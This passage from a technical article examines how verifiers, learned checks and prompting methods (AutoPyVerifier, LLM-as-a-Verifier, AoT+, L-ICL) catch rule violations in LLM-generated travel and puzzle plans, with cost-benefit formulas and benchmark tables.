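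If a verifier lacks a fact it needs to check a hard constraint, it should block the action. For example, if a traveler needs a room that accepts dogs and the database has no pet policy for a room, the verifier should reject the room or have someone ask the hotel. Rejecting these rooms will exclude some that do accept dogs.

### Learning checks from examples

People can often tell whether a particular trip is acceptable more easily than they can list every rule. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, use examples of this kind to produce executable checks:

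1. A language model reads a description of the task and some answers labelled right or wrong, and writes several small sets of Python checks.
2. The software runs each set on the labelled answers.
3. For a promising set, a model looks at wrong answers that passed and right answers that failed, and diagnoses the causes.
4. The model adds, removes or rewrites checks, and the search continues for 20 rounds.

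The final sets contained between one and six checks. The scores below are F1 percentages, which combine the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers accepted. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers for the search, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the other model's answers:

| Task | GPT-5.4's checks, before → after search | On another model's answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks, before → after search | On another model's answers |
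|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME) | 38.8 → 80.1 | 74.8 | 46.7 → 62.5 | 77.3 |
| Programming | 47.4 → 79.6 | 78.7 | 38.6 → 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Calling software functions | 30.1 → 85.1 | 49.7 | 55.6 → 96.4 | 74.3 |
| Following instructions | 28.5 → 42.6 | 37.1 | 29.4 → 81.5 | 79.5 |

The scores after search appear to come from the same labelled answers that guided the search, so the results on another model's answers are better evidence, though they also need careful reading. The published values fit an average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. By that measure, checks that rejected every answer would score 38.8% on AIME, exactly the score of GPT-5.4's first set. On the other model's function calls, the final checks written by GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both scored 49.7%, so each set may well have given every answer the same verdict.

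When GPT-4.1 could use the best checks as tools before answering, its accuracy rose on all four tasks. It rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on following instructions, but only from 61.7% to 63.3% on function calls. The experiment did not compare using the checks with giving the model extra attempts.

Nobody has tested this method on planning. It could reveal a constraint that nobody had written down, such as reception hours, if the labelled trips included failures of that kind. It could also learn a pattern that only happens to hold in the sample, such as valid trips leaving before noon. The checks are ordinary code, but a language model extracts the values they read, so a check can still give the wrong verdict if the model extracts the wrong price.

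### Scores instead of verdicts

When nobody can turn a requirement into code, a language model may have to judge the plan. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets more information from such a judge by using the probabilities it assigns to different scores.

Suppose a judge scores two trips on a 20-point scale. For the first, it assigns a 60% probability to a score of 18 and 40% to 16. For the second, it assigns 60% to 18 and 40% to 10. An ordinary judge would report the most likely score, 18, for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 17.2 and 14.8. The full method also averages over repeated evaluations and several criteria, such as whether the result meets the specification and whether the logs show errors.

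With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the method scored the successful attempt higher in up to 78.3% of pairs from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The rate was 74.7% with one evaluation per pair and 77.5% when 16 evaluations were averaged. Averaging reduces random variation but does not remove any consistent bias.

When the method chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5, the success rate was 86.5%, compared with 83.1% for a single attempt and 92.1% for a perfect selector. The method therefore achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

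This method helps choose between plans but doesn't enforce a constraint. If all five trips exceeded the budget, it would still pick one. Finer scores can also hide uncertainty. In 100 comparisons of the same two attempts at a database task, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale tied them 88 times and never scored the wrong one higher. The new method, with a 20-point scale, produced no ties but scored the wrong attempt higher 23 times.

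A developer could reject every plan that the verifier scores below a minimum. Raising the minimum would make the system accept fewer bad plans but reject more good ones. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the ROC curve, which plots this trade-off, determines the accuracy of systems that resample until the verifier accepts an answer and of systems that pick the highest-scoring answer.

### What false rejections cost

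A verifier may accept no invalid plans but wrongly reject a fraction $r$ of valid ones. If each attempt independently produces a valid plan with probability $p$, the chance that the verifier accepts one within ten attempts is $1-(1-p(1-r))^{10}$. A false rejection rate of 20% lowers this chance from 99% to 98% when $p$ is 40%, and from 34% to 28% when $p$ is 4%, so retries make up for most false rejections on easy problems.

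In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) simulated verifiers that reject correct answers or accept wrong ones on hard mathematics and programming problems. The method tested gave more attempts to problems that a similar model had solved before. A 20% false rejection rate barely reduced the method's advantage, but a 5% false acceptance rate almost eliminated it. At that 5% rate, if the model can't solve a problem, there is a 56% chance that the verifier will accept a wrong answer within 16 attempts.

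False rejections do more harm when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's analysis of a coding agent, filtering a single proposed fix through a language-model verifier cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. With one attempt, the agent resolved the most issues without a verifier, while a strict threshold helped from four attempts onwards. This comparison counts a wrong fix as no worse than no fix, so its results don't carry over to a rule that allows no exceptions.

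Retries also can't help if the verifier wrongly rejects every valid plan. Suppose it looks for rooms that allow dogs by searching each listing for the word "dogs", but the suitable listings all use the phrase "pets welcome" instead. The loop could run a hundred times and return nothing.

### Auditing a verifier

The simplest audit uses plans whose correct verdict is known. A developer can start with a valid trip and change one detail at a time:

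| Test trip | Correct verdict | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| $870, with every rule met | Accept | A check that rejects too much |
| Exactly $900 | Accept | "Less than" instead of "at most" |
| $920, with the room priced per night | Reject | Counting only one night |
| Room with no recorded pet rule | Reject or ask | Treating a missing fact as permission |
| Flight number one digit away from a real one | Reject | Silently correcting the plan |

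Invented cases may be easier to judge than a model's real mistakes, so the test should also include failed plans from the model in use. Iyengar recommends remeasuring the error rates whenever the model changes.

Each rule needs its own accuracy figures, because an overall score can hide a check like the airline baggage gate, which was right in only 5% of its blocks. A rule that rejects everything may also be faulty. Stroebl and colleagues found 28 programming problems on which every program that passed the ordinary tests failed a larger set of tests, regardless of which model wrote it, mainly because of a bug in how the larger set handled big numbers.

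The labels used to judge a verifier also need checking. In *Policy-Invisible Violations*, human reviewers changed 32 of 600 labels after reading what the agents had done, because cases designed to produce a violation didn't always produce one.

Someone who knows the policy should also compare it with the code, rule by rule. This can reveal written rules that the code doesn't check, as well as checks that match no written rule and may be blocking legitimate plans. While auditing Soteria, He and colleagues corrected and added rules this way. The comparison won't find a rule that nobody wrote down, as with the reception hours. Rejected plans won't reveal it either, so people also need to review a sample of the trips the verifier approved.

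## When is prompting alone enough?

An external verifier costs money to write and run, and every plan it rejects requires at least one more model call. Prompting alone is enough when these costs exceed the losses the verifier would prevent.

### What a check has to save

Suppose that with prompting alone a plan breaks a rule with probability $v$, and that each violation costs $L$ on average. A check catches a share $d$ of the violations, which is one minus its false acceptance rate. It costs $c$ per plan to run, including retries, and $D$ to build, spread over $N$ plans. The check is worth adding when

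$$v \times d \times L > c + \frac{D}{N}$$

In an invented example, 6% of a travel service's plans break a rule with prompting alone, and each violation costs $50. A check that catches 90% of these violations would cost $2,000 to build and $0.10 per plan to run. It would prevent an average loss of 0.06 × 0.9 × $50 = $2.70 per plan.

Over 1,000 plans, the check costs $2.10 per plan and saves the service $600 in total. Over 500 plans, it costs $4.10 per plan and loses $700. It breaks even at about 770 plans, but that number is very sensitive to the violation rate and the loss:

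| Violation rate | Loss per violation | Loss prevented per plan | Plans needed to recover $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $50 | $2.70 | 770 |
| 1% | $50 | $0.45 | 5,715 |
| 0.2% | $50 | $0.09 | Never |
| 0.2% | $5,000 | $9.00 | 225 |

In the third row, the check costs more to run than it saves, so it never pays for itself, however many plans it checks. A better model can move a service from the first row to the third. The last row has the same low violation rate as the third, but the check pays for itself quickly because each violation is expensive.

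The loss should be the cost of an invalid plan minus the cost of the customer's alternative. With the earlier figures of $200 for an invalid plan and $10 for no plan, catching a violation saves at most $190 when the retries also fail.

The running cost of a check depends mainly on whether it needs a model. *HALLMARK*, a July 2026 study of tools that look for false citations, puts rule-based tools at a fraction of a cent per citation and a single model call at a few cents. Agents cost two to five times as much as a single call, without a proportional gain. The study concludes that model-based checking is worth the cost only where false citations are common or a person reviews the flagged ones. Adding up three prices for a trip needs no model, so it falls at the cheap end of this range.

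Having a model write the check can also make it cheaper to build. When Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write the *TravelPlanner* checks, the code needed only small repairs. If this reduced the travel service's cost of building its check from $2,000 to $200, the check would break even after 77 plans instead of 770.

### How rare is rare enough?

A 6% violation rate may not sound alarming, but the chance that 20 plans in a row contain no violation is only

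$$0.94^{20} \approx 0.29$$

A service that issues 20 plans a day would go without a violation on fewer than one day in three. A check that catches 90% of violations would raise that to 89% of days. Both figures assume that violations are independent. If nearly all violations involve travellers with pets, most days without such travellers will have none, and the service could check only the requests that mention an animal.

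If each violation costs little, testing can show that violations are rare enough to ignore. With 10,000 plans and a loss of $50 per violation, the travel service's check saves money only if the violation rate is above about 0.67%. By the rule of three, 450 test plans without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that. If each violation cost $5,000, the test would need 45,000 plans without a violation, and building the check would almost certainly be cheaper.

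Even in the first case, someone has to decide whether each of the 450 test plans is valid. If a program does this, the developer has already built most of the check and only has to decide whether running it saves more than the $0.10 it costs.

The test plans also have to resemble the real ones. *SCHEDBench* (2026) gives models scheduling problems in ordinary language and counts the schedules that break no constraint. GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for 61.5% of the problems overall. The rate was 98.0% for job-shop problems, in which jobs share machines, but 20.0% for one kind of project scheduling and 4.8% for another group of 21 problems. A developer who tested only the job-shop problems might reasonably have decided that the model needed no check.

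### Buying accuracy from a better model

A developer can also lower the violation rate by paying for a stronger model. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, made this an expensive choice in September 2024. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested it on 600 small Blocksworld problems:

| Model | Valid plans | Cost per 100 problems | Approximate cost per valid plan |
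|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | $0.65 | 1.8 cents |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | $0.44 | 0.8 cents |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | $3.69 | 6.5 cents |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | $42.12 | 43 cents |

(The published costs aren't broken down by type of puzzle, so the last column is only approximate.)

These models and prices are now out of date. Even then, Fast Downward, a classical planning program, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer at almost no cost. It took about a quarter of a second per problem, while o1-preview took 40 seconds.

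Spending more on o1-preview also didn't guarantee valid plans. It wrote full plans for 54 of 100 Blocksworld problems that had been made impossible, and a sound verifier would have rejected all 54.

One o1-preview answer cost as much as about 65 GPT-4o answers, but the extra answers help only if something can pick out a valid one. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up first posted in October 2024, found that other ways of spending the same money could do as well as o1. On one task, a cheap model with up to 50 verified attempts reached 97% for $2.48. Putting o1 into a larger system with a verifier also improved its results.

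A result like the 97% depends on how likely the cheap model is to guess a valid answer. Calendar scheduling is close to the best case. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, describe the task as finding a slot between 9:00 and 17:00, and call it the easiest of the four they tested. A one-hour meeting that starts on the hour or half-hour has only 15 possible times in a day, so 50 sufficiently varied guesses would cover them all. A short program could also try every time without a model. Verified guessing is much less promising for a route through ten cities.

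Prompting alone can be enough with newer models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a system of agents that produces formal planning descriptions. On the three Natural Plan tasks, the system only matched GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash working alone, because they already solved nearly everything. It did help the smaller GPT-5-mini, raising its score from 88% to 93.3% on calendar scheduling, from 24% to 53.3% on meeting planning and from 2% to 8% on trip planning. For trip planning, using a larger model alone would have worked far better than building the system around GPT-5-mini.

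Asking the model to write new solver code for each request avoids most of the development work, but it isn't reliably better than asking for the answer directly. Amonkar and colleagues compared the two approaches for six models on four tasks, with no hand-written code examples. Asking directly did better in 15 of the 24 comparisons, and in 12 of the 16 that involved reasoning models. Most of the logic errors they examined in the code were wrongly stated constraints, such as a start time entered as an end time, and a solver can't detect these. Prompting is therefore a reasonable choice when the only alternative is untested solver code.

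### AoT+: showing the model how to search

Some prompting methods are designed to make a verifier unnecessary. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) introduced AoT+, an improved version of Algorithm of Thoughts. Its worked examples show a whole search, including wrong turns and returns to earlier positions, instead of just the successful steps.

To build an example, the researchers take one successful attempt at a problem and four failed ones. They join randomly chosen parts of these attempts and always end with the steps that reach the goal. The example also restates the current situation at intervals and numbers each one, so the model can return to an earlier one without working it out again. On the trip with the dog, this would mean writing down the bookings and the remaining budget after each choice.

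These are the success rates on two planning tasks:

| Task and model | Chain-of-thought | LLM-Modulo | AoT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, GPT-4 | 35% | 82% | 82% |
| Blocksworld, GPT-4o | 34% | 48% | 73% |
| Blocksworld, Claude | 43% | 19% | 82% |
| Blocksworld, LLaMA 3.1 405B | 25% | 34% | 77% |
| Logistics, GPT-4 | 14% | 70% | 80% |
| Logistics, GPT-4o | 16% | 56% | 70% |
| Logistics, Claude | 27% | 26% | 53% |
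| Logistics, LLaMA 3.1 405B | 5% | 30% | 75% |

The gain over chain-of-thought is large and comes mostly from restating the current state. Without this restatement, GPT-4 solved 44–45% of the Blocksworld problems. It made almost no difference whether a person or a random process chose the incorrect steps. Bohnet and colleagues' self-critique prompts also worked best when the model had to write down the state after every action.

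The comparison with LLM-Modulo is much weaker evidence. A loop with a sound verifier can't score lower than its own first attempts, because it keeps every valid plan. Claude's 19% with LLM-Modulo, against 43% with chain-of-thought, must therefore reflect a worse starting prompt or trouble with the output format. Sel and colleagues note that LLM-Modulo was optimised for GPT-4. The GPT-4 scores of 82% and 70% also match figures that Valmeekam and colleagues cite from earlier tests, and the 82% came from only a subset of the problems. If Sel and colleagues reused those figures, the two methods may not have been tested on the same problems.

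AoT+ was cheaper to run. On Blocksworld with GPT-4, LLM-Modulo used about three times as many tokens per problem as AoT+, though most of the extra tokens were input, which costs less. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, a common ratio at the time, LLM-Modulo was about 2.5 times as expensive on both tasks.

But 18% of GPT-4's Blocksworld answers with AoT+ were still wrong, and no verifier had rejected them. AoT+ can be combined with a verifier, since VAL could check each plan once without using any more tokens. Someone also has to obtain correct solutions for the AoT+ examples. The method may add less to reasoning models, which already search and backtrack without such examples, but Sel and colleagues didn't test any.

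### L-ICL: using the verifier before deployment

Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, use a verifier to improve the prompt and then remove it. Their method, L-ICL, works like this in a maze:

1. The model writes a plan as a series of small steps, such as listing the moves possible from each cell.
2. A simulator finds the first move that breaks a rule. Perhaps the model went east from cell (3, 4), where there is a wall.
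3. The software adds a one-line example to the prompt, which gives the correct answer for that cell: only north and south are possible.
4. The process repeats on other training puzzles, and then the prompt stays fixed.

The finished system makes one model call per problem and needs no simulator. The table gives the share of plans without an illegal move, using DeepSeek V3 and 60 training puzzles. The last column also requires the plan to reach the goal:

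| Puzzle | Best other prompting method | ReAct with simulator feedback | L-ICL | L-ICL, goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 grid with two rooms | 59% | 55% | 89% | 89% |
| 10×10 maze | 7% | 6% | 40% | 21% |
| Sokoban layout without boxes | 25% | 21% | 63% | 49% |
| Sokoban with one box | 36% | 3% | 46% | 20% |
| Blocksworld, five blocks | 50% | 51% | 68% | 66% |

On the 8×8 grid, about 2,000 characters of corrections in the prompt did better than 20,000 characters of complete solutions. The corrections also carried over to larger problems, with success on 15×15 mazes rising from 9% to 49% after 120 training mazes of 10×10 cells.

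In the third column, L-ICL beats a ReAct agent that received feedback from a simulator. This shows that good examples can help more than feedback during the task. The simulator didn't block illegal moves, however, so the comparison doesn't show how L-ICL would do against a verifier that enforces the rules.

L-ICL's error rates are very high for a hard constraint. Between 11% and 60% of its plans contained an illegal move, and some legal plans missed the goal, most often in Sokoban with a box. DeepSeek V3 is an old model, but newer models also made many mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on the maze rose from 10% to 76%, which still leaves about one maze in four unsolved.

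L-ICL also doesn't spare developers the work of building a verifier. If they have a simulator that can run in the live system, there is little benefit in switching it off. The method makes more sense when correct answers exist for past cases but not for new ones, for example because an expert has to provide them. Those answers don't have to be perfect. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on the maze, 57% of plans were legal after clean corrections, compared with 36% after the researchers had corrupted half of them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the corrections, 35% of plans were legal.

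### Where a prompt will do

Prompting is enough when measured violations are rare and each one does little harm. Examples include a draft itinerary that the traveller reads before booking anything and a reservation with free cancellation. The latest models make this case more common, since they pass more than 90% of *TravelPlanner* requests when the prompt states every rule, though whether the remaining failures matter depends on how the plan is used.

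A separate check is also unnecessary when the tool already refuses invalid actions, as the retail tools in τ²-bench often did. The violation rate in the formula then counts only the invalid actions that the tool accepts, and there may be none. The developer should confirm that the tool enforces the actual rule.

Some requirements, such as that a trip be relaxing, are preferences that no program can test. These fit naturally in the prompt, perhaps with a model as a soft critic. It isn't always obvious which requirements are of this kind. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) examined 73 rules from a credit agent in live use and found that 24 of them needed judgement. All the language models it tested tended to overstate what a verifier could check, though 24 rules are too few to show precisely by how much. A developer would do better to write the check and run it on known cases than to ask a model whether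 the rule is checkable.

A requirement that needs judgement can still be too important to leave to a prompt alone. If a lender must treat applicants fairly and there is no formal test for fairness, that is a reason to have a person review decisions. A program may also be able to check part of a vague requirement. It can't tell whether a hotel is peaceful, but it can reject one above a nightclub if the data include the address.

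### Where it won't

Prompting alone isn't enough for actions that are expensive or impossible to undo, such as paying for a non-refundable flight or deleting a live database. Nor is it enough when customers have a reason to argue with the rule or lie about the facts, because an average violation rate from ordinary requests doesn't measure how often the agent breaks the rule in those cases. If the law or a contract allows no exceptions, the cost comparison is the wrong test, because the organisation has already agreed not to trade violations against savings.

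Whether prompting alone is enough can also depend on volume. If there is one violation per thousand plans and each violation costs $50, a service that issues 10,000 plans a day loses about $500 a day. A check that cost $2,000 to build, caught 90% of the violations and ran for a tenth of a cent per plan would pay for itself in less than five days.

The check doesn't have to cover everything the agent does. A cheap check can run before every payment, while a more expensive review by a model can be saved for the most important steps. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested selective review on coding agents, using a model to compare possible next actions. Reviewing only the closing phase covered 4% of the steps and cost 1.29 times as much as no review, and the agent resolved 76.6% of its tasks. When every fifth step was reviewed, which covered 21% of them, the agent resolved 75.0%. The success rates were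 similar, but reviewing only the closing phase took about a fifth as many reviews. For the trip with the dog, the restaurants and the early flight can stay in the prompt, and the program needs to check only the budget, the pet rule and the traveller's confirmation before the agent pays.
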